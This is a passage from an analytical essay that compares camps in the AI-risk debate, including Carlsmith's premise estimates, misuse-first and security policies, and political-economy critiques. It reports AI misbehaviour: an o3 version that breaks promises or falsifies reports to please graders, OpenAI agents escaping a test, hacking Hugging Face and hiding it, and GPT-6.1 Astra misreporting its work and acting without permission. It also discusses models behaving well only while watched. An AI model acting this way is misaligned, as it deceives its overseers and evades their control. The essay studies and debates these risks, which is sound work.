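The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task done at all costs. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

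This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce aims that nobody intended. It also makes good test results less reassuring, because a model that aims to please graders will tend to do well on tests. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and less certain. And because these versions had no safety training, we can't infer from the percentages how often the o3 that customers used would break a promise.

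Wanting a grader's approval is also very different from wanting to take over the world. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" both for a model that wants approval for its own sake and for one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, perhaps by avoiding further training. Their method doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that only wants approval may be fairly manageable while people control the grader, although Højmark and colleagues warn that even such a model might eventually try to seize the grading process. A model with a hidden further aim would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

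### Could people win, or try again?

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents loss of control as the "one easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares think we can make about superhuman AI. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. A beginner playing a strong chess program can safely predict that they will lose without knowing what the winning move will be.

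One objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice. Some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and experiments that take time, however clever the scientist. People would also have other AI systems to help defend them, if those systems were on their side.

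Carlsmith also lists ways round these limits. A misaligned system could pay, persuade or threaten people into doing physical work for it, and its copies might coordinate better than any human organisation. It could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. These replies are convincing for a true superintelligence, but less so for a system that is only a little better than people, or better at only some things. The claim that a superintelligence would prevail is therefore safer than it first sounds, but only because a system must be so capable to count as one. It is harder to say whether people will learn to control the weaker systems that come first, and then apply what they learned.

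Engineers normally learn from failure by, for example, studying a collapsed bridge to build the next one better. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence because a failed attempt would kill the engineers. The best objection is that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that humanity can survive and learn from. Carlsmith thought it plausible in 2021 that AI systems would steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people would contain them and respond with recalls, laws and treaties.

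Pessimists reply that a system too weak to win has a reason to behave, so its good conduct doesn't show what it would do if it could win, and a fix that works on it may only teach it not to get caught. Carlsmith accepts that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release and then change course when its odds improved. The o3 experiment makes this more plausible, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. But people can examine a model's internals as well as its behavior, and they can test a weak system in situations designed to make it wrongly think it could win. The "no second try" claim is correct about the first system that people can't correct, but earlier systems may still teach them something useful.

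### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith makes a similar argument but gives each step a probability. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

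| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
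| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's numbers from April 2021 give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

He asked readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He treated the product as a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to disaster, such as a system that escapes before anyone chooses to use it.

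Splitting an argument into many premises can also bias the answer downward, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who habitually says 90 per cent will get 81 per cent from two premises and 53 per cent from six. People may also fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier premises had come true. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". As a partial check, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that this helped much, since he was already used to his first answer.

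*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a different worry, that Carlsmith asks how likely people are to avoid a bad outcome when he should ask how likely they are to reach a good one. One path to a good outcome might be to try to get the main developers to slow down while researchers work on alignment. Both questions should lead to the same answer in principle, but people may notice how many things have to go right when they have to describe a plausible path to safety.

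Carlsmith also had doubts about his own judgment, because the friends he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. He expected this to colour his thinking in ways that were hard to correct.

### How far apart the pessimists are

Carlsmith's 5 per cent isn't quite comparable with Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, because their estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence. If we assume that people can build the systems Carlsmith describes, his 2021 numbers give about 8 per cent. If we also assume strong incentives to build them and a hard alignment problem, they give about 25 per cent. His figure for superintelligence would presumably be higher, since his definition covers much weaker systems.

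A large gap remains. To get 95 per cent from the last five premises, a person would need to give each one about 99 per cent on average. Extreme pessimists could be that sure of each premise separately, but they more plausibly think that building something far more capable than people, without knowing how to set its aims, makes all the later failures likely together.

This difference affects what work seems worthwhile. On Carlsmith's numbers, research that halves the probability of the third premise halves the total risk, from about 5 to about 2.6 per cent. For someone who puts 99 per cent on each of the five premises, research that lowers one to 90 per cent still leaves a risk of about 86 per cent. Moderate pessimists can therefore value ordinary safety research, while extreme pessimists tend to see it as a way to feel better about a project that nobody should be running.

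Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is a high estimate for someone at a company that builds these systems. But Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports.

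The two judgements are about different systems. Hubinger fears that AI will build smarter versions of itself until it becomes superintelligent, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger sees no clear way to align such a system. Someone can consistently think that today's models are fairly safe but the next decade is not. Hubinger's estimate is also more alarming than Carlsmith's "more than 10 per cent", because it covers only extinction within ten years, while Carlsmith's covers any existential catastrophe by 2070. Still, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is right that there is no scientific way to determine such odds, so the estimates are useful for comparing how worried people are but don't measure the danger.

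### Which companion beliefs the argument needs

**Fast progress.** Pessimists often expect superintelligence soon, but their core argument doesn't depend on it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence built in 2090 would be just as deadly, and Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on a particular date. An early arrival matters for urgency, and for an estimate like Hubinger's that covers only ten years. A separate belief is that AI will quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Carlsmith doesn't consider this essential either, but it would make a second try less likely, since people would have little time to learn from weaker systems.

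The core argument needs some trust in multi-step theoretical reasoning, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Amodei's complaint about vague conceptual arguments is partly a refusal to give this trust. But trust in such reasoning comes in degrees. Carlsmith reasons in just as many steps as Yudkowsky and Soares and ends up with a modest probability, partly because he thinks detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. Experiments like Højmark and colleagues' can replace some of the theory about what training produces, but not yet the theory behind the claim that a superintelligence would win.

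Pessimists also tend to doubt that small accidents will give enough warning. Whether their argument needs this doubt depends on what the warnings would achieve. If a frightening accident persuades governments to ban superintelligence, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can still be true, but people survive because nobody builds it. If accidents teach developers how to align the next system, the claim that they get no second try is much weaker.

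There were several such accidents in 2026. In July, FBC News reports, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. By August OpenAI had paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released the model in September.

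Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra could do more without human help than earlier models, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

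This case supports the pessimists because a more capable model was less aligned, only weeks after OpenAI had called its predecessor a significant step forward. But the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a product launch, which counts against pessimism. An extreme pessimist will answer that the tests caught a model that was bad at hiding its faults. That could be true, but if pessimists treat a failed test as evidence that alignment is hard and a passed test as evidence that the model is hiding something, no test result could count in favour of alignment. They should say what result would reassure them. Evidence from inside the model, such as a reliable way to detect deception that doesn't show in its output, would be a reasonable answer.

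**An enforced international halt.** Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The core argument is a strong reason for a ban, but to support one, people must also believe that states can detect and stop violators, that the extra time would be used well, and that whoever enforces the ban would not abuse the power. If building superintelligence means near-certain death, even an oppressive ban that some developers evade may look attractive. If the risk is 5 or 10 per cent, people can reasonably disagree about whether it justifies giving up the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. Carlsmith's report leaves open what to do.

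His pessimism about international cooperation also weakens the case for a halt. In 2021 he compared such cooperation with climate change, and his doubts about it were one reason he expected reckless developers to use dangerous systems. Those doubts also apply to a treaty that would stop them. But he noted that countries have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. The same month Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

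## Misuse first: AI as normal technology, and the security view

Two groups that worry more about misuse than misalignment fear many of the same attacks but recommend nearly opposite policies. One expects AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, and sees a criminal with an AI model as a worse version of a familiar problem. The other expects extremely powerful AI soon and wants to keep it from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments guard enriched uranium.

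The fullest statement of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might outgrow human control. They present the essay as a worldview, not a proof, and think that the assumptions, vocabulary and predictions of any worldview like this reinforce each other and "form a tight bundle". Their later writing suggests that the parts of their own worldview are less tightly connected than that.

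### Why new abilities take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use, is the slowest stage because organisations have to change how they work. For example, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

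Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own checks, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its results in those checks partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

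Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so the mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't refute it. Firms handing consequential work to AI within a year or two of it becoming able to do that work would be better evidence against it. The most doubtful assumption is that organisations will keep adapting at human speed, because AI agents could rewrite a firm's software and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what a firm knows is never written down, and that learning by trial and error is slow when errors hurt people. Self-driving cars, for example, took over two decades, whereas a program called AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours.

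### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor judge a technology by how much it increases people's power, meaning their ability to change their surroundings. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

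Mathematics has probably moved towards the chess end since "AI as Normal Technology" was published. But in mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check the result without touching the outside world, which it can't do for running a hospital. The paper's theory would predict that AI improves fastest on tasks that can be checked this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe capable AI becoming uncontrollable in two steps: it gains power, and then it acts against people. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. Their methods include audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-outs, reversible actions, and "least privilege", or giving a system only the access its task needs. A hospital could let the flaw-finding model into one network for one afternoon,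 record every command and block all outside connections. Having a person approve each command would be safer only in theory, because the person would soon start approving everything.

They expect firms to do most of this willingly, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the strongest safety record and did best commercially, while the less careful Cruise and Uber dropped out. They admit that social media was an exception, because its harms are hard to trace to any one product and competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms.

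AI companies' own tests in 2026 gave mixed evidence for this view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped many of these escapes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But these rich companies didn't take those precautions even when they were deliberately testing for danger, so it seems optimistic to expect market pressure to make everyone else careful.

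### Defences outside the model

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can discourage casual criminals but can't be the main defence against misuse, because harmful requests often look the same as legitimate ones. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise public profiles, then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments ask for the same things every day, so a model strict enough to refuse the attacker would be useless to them.

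The better defences are "downstream" of the model, at the points an attack must get through. For the email, these are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, and for a biological weapon, they are checks on people who order dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor also think powerful AI often shifts the offence–defence balance towards defenders, because they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. A model that refuses to look for flaws doesn't help them do this.

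The argument about context is convincing for requests involving emails and software flaws, but weaker for some others. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making a virus more contagious, so a model can refuse nearly everyone who asks for them, with little loss.

### How far "misuse-first" fits them

Narayanan and Kapoor are misuse-first only in a limited sense. They take misuse more seriously than catastrophic misalignment, and much of their safety policy is defence against attackers. But they rank other dangers above both. They write that if AI is normal technology, the risks of inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and concentration of power become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". That ranking puts them closer to concentration-first. They also deny that bioterrorism is specifically an AI risk, since terrorists can already find information about weapons online and the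 same defences apply with or without AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle it. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation won't reveal whether a war is coming. A speculative risk in this sense can still be large, and a 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep measuring.

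Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger because AI has to earn trust in small tasks before anyone gives it large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible robs a shop, its makers will shut it down long before it runs a factory. This argument works for a stupid robot but less well for a model that behaves well because it detects that someone is watching. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it inferred the grader wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to inspect the model's internals. They may be right, but this is a prediction about unfinished research.

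### Two arguments that people can separate

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" about AI. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable.

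Thompson disagrees about safety. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his objection, AI develops dangerous abilities, for example in hacking and biology, that even its makers don't foresee. On this view, past technologies are a poor guide to AI, and governments may need extraordinary powers, such as the power to stop companies from selling a model.

In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their views on jobs and misuse rest on different arguments. They expect slow effects on jobs because diffusion is slow. Their confidence about misuse comes from the offence–defence balance and society's ability to strengthen its defences. They accept that slow diffusion doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

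The first argument may count against the second. Most defenders are organisations, such as hospitals, schools and power companies. A hospital has to test each software update and install it when no patient depends on the machine. If organisations take years to adopt AI and criminals take an afternoon, slow diffusion helps the criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that under-defended institutions "will be at real risk", but they don't treat this as a consequence of their theory of diffusion.

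Some people reject the forecast but are open to the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because it is especially important not to slow down the people building defences when a technology is abnormally powerful.

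### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to pursue resilience and reject nonproliferation. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it starts. Nonproliferation tries to prevent harm by limiting who can obtain dangerous capabilities, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

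They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce and difficult to make, whereas the main techniques for building AI are public. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, the important question is what defenders do with the time. Gaining more would take increasingly strict controls over what companies release and researchers publish. (In June 2026 the US government did use export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.)

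They also think nonproliferation makes failure worse. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one weakness affects everyone, as when computer worms spread across Windows computers worldwide in the 2000s. If an approved model then leaks, a society that relied on secrecy has few other defences. Restrictions also concentrate the market, and Narayanan and Kapoor value open models partly as a check on that concentration.

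Their historical examples are the US government's attempts to restrict encryption and instructions for making bombs. In the 1990s, officials tried to control exports of encryption software and secure a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of these efforts, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This example favours their view because encryption mainly protects people. It shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but not that every capability will be mainly protective.

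Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They call controls on chip exports modest, and they accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. An intervention becomes "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, as it does more of the following: acting on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypassing normal lawmaking. Part of the reason, they argue in the original essay, is that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also dismiss estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, because these are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

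Resilience includes protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government, building early-warning systems and paying people to report software flaws, all of which would be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. It also includes promoting open models and spreading authority among several regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these two policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend them cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

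This programme's weak point is the government that would have to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States has underinvested in resilience because it is bad at ordinary policymaking, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. A president can restrict a handful of companies much more easily. If the realistic alternative to restricting models is a resilience plan that never receives funding, restriction looks better than it does in their comparison. They answer that relying on restriction would only increase the damage when the capability eventually spreads.

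### The security view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why someone might still prefer restriction. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We were lucky that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. If anyone could have made one at home from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, arresting people afterwards would have been no use, because a few people in any large population want to kill as many others as they can.

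Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no body can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

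If the danger is a weapon that anyone can make, the hypothesis points towards extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom describes a version in which everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video. He knows that such a system could serve a tyrant, but argues that a world with a black ball might offer no comfortable choice.

Some invented numbers show how access and defence trade off. Suppose a million people have the means to start a catastrophic attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and nothing stops an attempt. The chance of at least one attack that year is

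1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Limiting access to 10,000 people reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. Defences that stop 99 of every 100 attempts have the same effect, even if all million people keep their access. But if access then spreads to 100 million people, the chance returns to 63 per cent despite those defences. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts would be a very good result against online fraud, but it may not be enough against a plague, where a single success could be catastrophic. This is why the case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

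*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar thinking to states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to become powerful enough to decide which country dominates the others. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and national competitiveness. They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to build superintelligence for itself should expect rivals to sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing its data centres. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, companies would protect their models' parameters from theft, and models would have safeguards against malicious users.

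This package isn't purely misuse-first either, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also take loss of control seriously. It is a security view because it treats AI as a potential weapon and emphasizes who holds it.

| | Normal technology | Security view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI | Powerful, but not beyond people who use AI | Possibly superintelligent, and soon |
| Main defence | Resilience | Restricted access, backed by deterrence |
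| Who must act | Many organisations, from hospitals to software firms | A few governments and AI companies |
| How it could fail | Defenders move too slowly | Capabilities leak or spread anyway |

Whether restriction can work depends largely on how closely chips resemble uranium. Training the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so governments can limit who can train them. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Chip controls can therefore delay new capabilities but do little about those already public.

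### What the cyberattacks of 2026 show

Cybersecurity is the best available test of both packages, because attackers already use AI and defenders keep records. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined agent software that security professionals had designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents searched more thoroughly and worked faster than human attackers. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

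The report supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that old defences work against new attackers, but it doesn't show that organisations will use those defences. David Chismon of the same agency had warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and he expected the imbalance to produce more attacks. The role of open models gives the security view some support. But restricting the most advanced models wouldn't have stopped these attackers, because they used cheap ones, and banning the testing software would also have taken it from defenders.

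A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a more worrying result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's simulated company network, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

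The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team matters most, because current agents are noisy and therefore easier to detect. Even so, the test weakens the comforting part of the November report. Following good practice may be enough against a criminal with a cheap model, but Zero Energy was well protected and was still compromised. If open models remain only months behind, criminals could have similar abilities during 2027. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience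 immediately.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 per cent of them, much the same share as before, but because the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws rose from 700 or fewer to about 1,400. The count also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw produces, and it leaves out the forgotten passwords and careless settings that let many attackers in.

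These figures are consistent with AI helping both sides, and with defenders finding far more flaws than criminals use. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC described a marked rise in attacks. The evidence so far favours a mixed policy, in which developers delay the release of the most capable models while defenders use them to repair important systems. Both camps could accept this for a few months, but they would disagree about what to do afterwards.

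### What the rivals agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor have also looked for common ground with people who expect superintelligence. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Two months later they joined three *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. It lists eleven points of agreement. The project grew out of a two-day workshop where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

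Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would in that case have failed or stopped being useful. The dispute is therefore much more about forecasting than the two titles suggest.

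They also agreed that governments should support independent audits, protect whistleblowers and require companies to be open about their safety measures. They agreed that no current AI should control critical systems on its own, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, because nobody has solved alignment and tests may miss the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor signed on to this last point even though they had called catastrophic misalignment speculative. It is consistent with their preference for limiting what AI can do over trusting its aims.

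Some of the shared forecasts have held up badly, even though opponents agreed on them. All six authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but that forecast had already failed in mathematics by late 2026. They did better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, which they thought AI might largely master by 2027 or 2028. They named ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as a possible example. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it in November 2026, with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

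The two sides still disagree about where progress will get stuck. *AI 2027* expects a dramatic acceleration once AI can do AI research by itself, and it treats alignment as essential because it expects other methods of control to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

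## Concentration first: political economy and AI ethics

People who put concentration of power first can avoid much of that forecasting dispute. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) set out the AI Now Institute's view that the AI industry is taking economic and political control away from the public, "whether or not the technology even works well". Their argument concerns political economy, meaning how ownership and political power decide who gains from a technology. Researchers in AI ethics make a related argument that starts from the people AI systems have already hurt, few of whom had any say in how the systems were used.

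### Ownership and who gains

The political-economy argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI models need huge amounts of computing power and data, and their makers need a way to reach customers.
2. A few companies, mainly Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, already control most of these things.
3. Companies that control what everyone else needs can set the terms and keep most of the gains.
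4. They can spend those gains on protecting their position, for example by lobbying or by buying stakes in possible rivals.
5. AI will therefore make them more powerful unless some other group is strong enough to stop them.

A start-up that builds the flaw-finding model will probably have to rent computers from a big cloud company, and its easiest way to reach hospitals may be through office software that the same company sells. The cloud company then earns money even if the start-up never makes a profit. Brennan and colleagues describe OpenAI in 2025 as a much larger example. It was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue.

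Cheaper models might seem to weaken the second premise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, at a fraction of the computing cost. Brennan and colleagues reply that cheaper AI increases demand for computing, and that companies with popular software gain as well. When shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 per cent on the news, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. This is a fair point about profits, but if scarce and cheap computing both strengthen the same companies, it is hard to see what would count against the argument. A large shift of customers to open-weight models that they run on their own machines might count against it.

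In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson support the argument with the history of earlier technologies. They reject the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that technology which makes firms more productive will also raise wages. They argue that wages rise only if the technology makes workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In medieval England, better mills and ploughs mostly enriched landowners and the Church. Early in the Industrial Revolution, British workers' hours grew longer while their real wages hardly rose. Conditions improved later, when new industries needed more workers and those workers formed unions and won the vote.

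This history shows that shared gains aren't automatic, but that people have won them before. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer AI towards tools that help workers, partly through taxes and subsidies. They are more hopeful than AI Now, which would rather support innovation that doesn't have AI at its centre.

### People with little say

Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), lost a job co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the costs and biases of large language models. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru argues that the internet, from which these models learn, "represents hegemonic views", meaning the views of people who already dominate. Even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male.

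The first premise of the ethics argument concerns biased data. The second is that powerful institutions use AI on people who can't refuse it, such as immigrants facing deportation or patients whose insurer has denied a claim. The third is that the people who build and buy the systems rarely suffer from their mistakes, and so have little reason to fix them. The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, extends the argument to the people who supply the industry, such as the Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid it. Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026) summarises the book's claim that the AI industry is creating a new form of colonialism.

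These writers add that talk of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru describes a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world are both advertising the same imaginary machine.

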